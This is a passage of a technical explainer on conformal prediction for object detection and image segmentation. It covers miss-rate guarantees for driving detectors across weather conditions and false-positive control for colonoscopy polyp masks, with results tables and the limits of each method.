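A guarantee covers missed objects only if the calibration counts them. Many conformal methods for detectors match each box with a true object and discard unmatched objects. Andéol and colleagues note that early work on box margins did this. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, identify two later examples, one that calibrates classes and box positions for detected objects and one that calibrates only the classes of detected road users.

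A conformal guarantee about predicted boxes can sound much stronger than it is, because it applies only to detected objects. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians, and a conformal method guarantees that 90% of the detected ones lie completely inside their enlarged boxes. This covers 54 of the 100 pedestrians, since the 40 missed ones have no box and are not counted in the 90%.

A method with a fixed score threshold can cover missed objects by enlarging the remaining boxes, but this fails if an image has no boxes. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of railway signals in which two of three pretrained detectors could not meet the target for this reason.

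### What a recall guarantee costs

Taylor and colleagues applied conformal risk control to YOLOv8 with a target of 20% missed objects, on BDD100K and on DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. They counted an object as missed if no predicted box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. This is the usual rule for boxes, and it is stricter than the one in SeqCRC's first step.

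| Test images | Source of the threshold | Objects missed | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All four conditions together | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each condition | The same condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | The same night conditions | Within the 20% target | 43–117 |

The fog result shows why it matters which images count as "similar". The threshold may well keep the average over all four conditions below 20%, but that average offers little protection to a car that stays in fog for an hour. A separate threshold for each condition solves this only if the system can recognise the condition. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image but couldn't reliably distinguish fog.

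At night, the detector meets the target miss rate only by producing dozens of false boxes per image, far too many for a car to brake for. Between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box even at a score threshold of 0.001, so no threshold can guarantee a miss rate as low as 5% or 10% there.

The number of false boxes also depends on what the annotators labelled. Taylor and colleagues cite a study of lung nodules in CT scans with a target miss rate of 10%. The guarantee came with 2.25 false detections per scan for nodules that at least three doctors had marked, and 118 per scan for a set of nodules on which fewer doctors agreed.

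A meta classifier could reduce this problem, as it did for the KITTI pedestrians. Conformal risk control works with any number that ranks the boxes, so a developer can threshold the meta classifier's probability instead of the detector's score. Taylor and colleagues have trained such a classifier with gradient boosting on 68 features per box but have not yet tested it with the guarantee.

### Limiting false-positive pixels

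The same approach can limit false positives in segmentation by shrinking the predicted area instead of adding boxes. Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, do this for polyps in colonoscopy images. They shrink the predicted mask either by raising the probability a pixel needs to be included or by *erosion*, which repeatedly removes the outermost layer of pixels. The remaining pixels form the "confidence mask", and the system marks the removed pixels as uncertain.

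The user sets a tolerance for false-positive pixels, such as 1% of the original mask's area. For each calibration image, the method finds the smallest amount of shrinking that meets this tolerance. It then picks an amount large enough for about 90% of the images. With 250 calibration images, this is the 226th smallest value, since 251 × 0.9 = 225.9, which rounds up to 226. For a new image from the same source, the chance that the false-positive pixels stay within the tolerance is at least 90%. This guarantee limits how often an image exceeds the tolerance, whereas SeqCRC limits an average error.

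| Tolerance | Images within tolerance, no shrinking | Images within tolerance, higher probability required | Area kept, higher probability required | Area kept, erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 93% | 70% | 58% |
| 1% | 17% | 93% | 53% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 91% | 47% | 11% |

Erosion also kept about 90% of the images within the tolerance, but it removed more of the mask because it does not use the network's probabilities. This also lets it work with commercial systems that output only a finished mask.

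Both methods remove many correct pixels, so limiting false positives creates new misses. At a tolerance of 1%, the version that uses probabilities discards about 40% of the correctly marked polyp pixels. SeqCRC has the opposite problem, because its limit on misses creates false boxes.

An image can also meet the tolerance with a useless mask, because the method divides the number of false-positive pixels by the area of the original mask. If a mask of 1,000 pixels shrinks to ten and all ten are wrong, the false-positive share is 10/1,000, or 1%. Mossina and Friedrich show a real example in which the remaining confidence mask contains only false-positive pixels.
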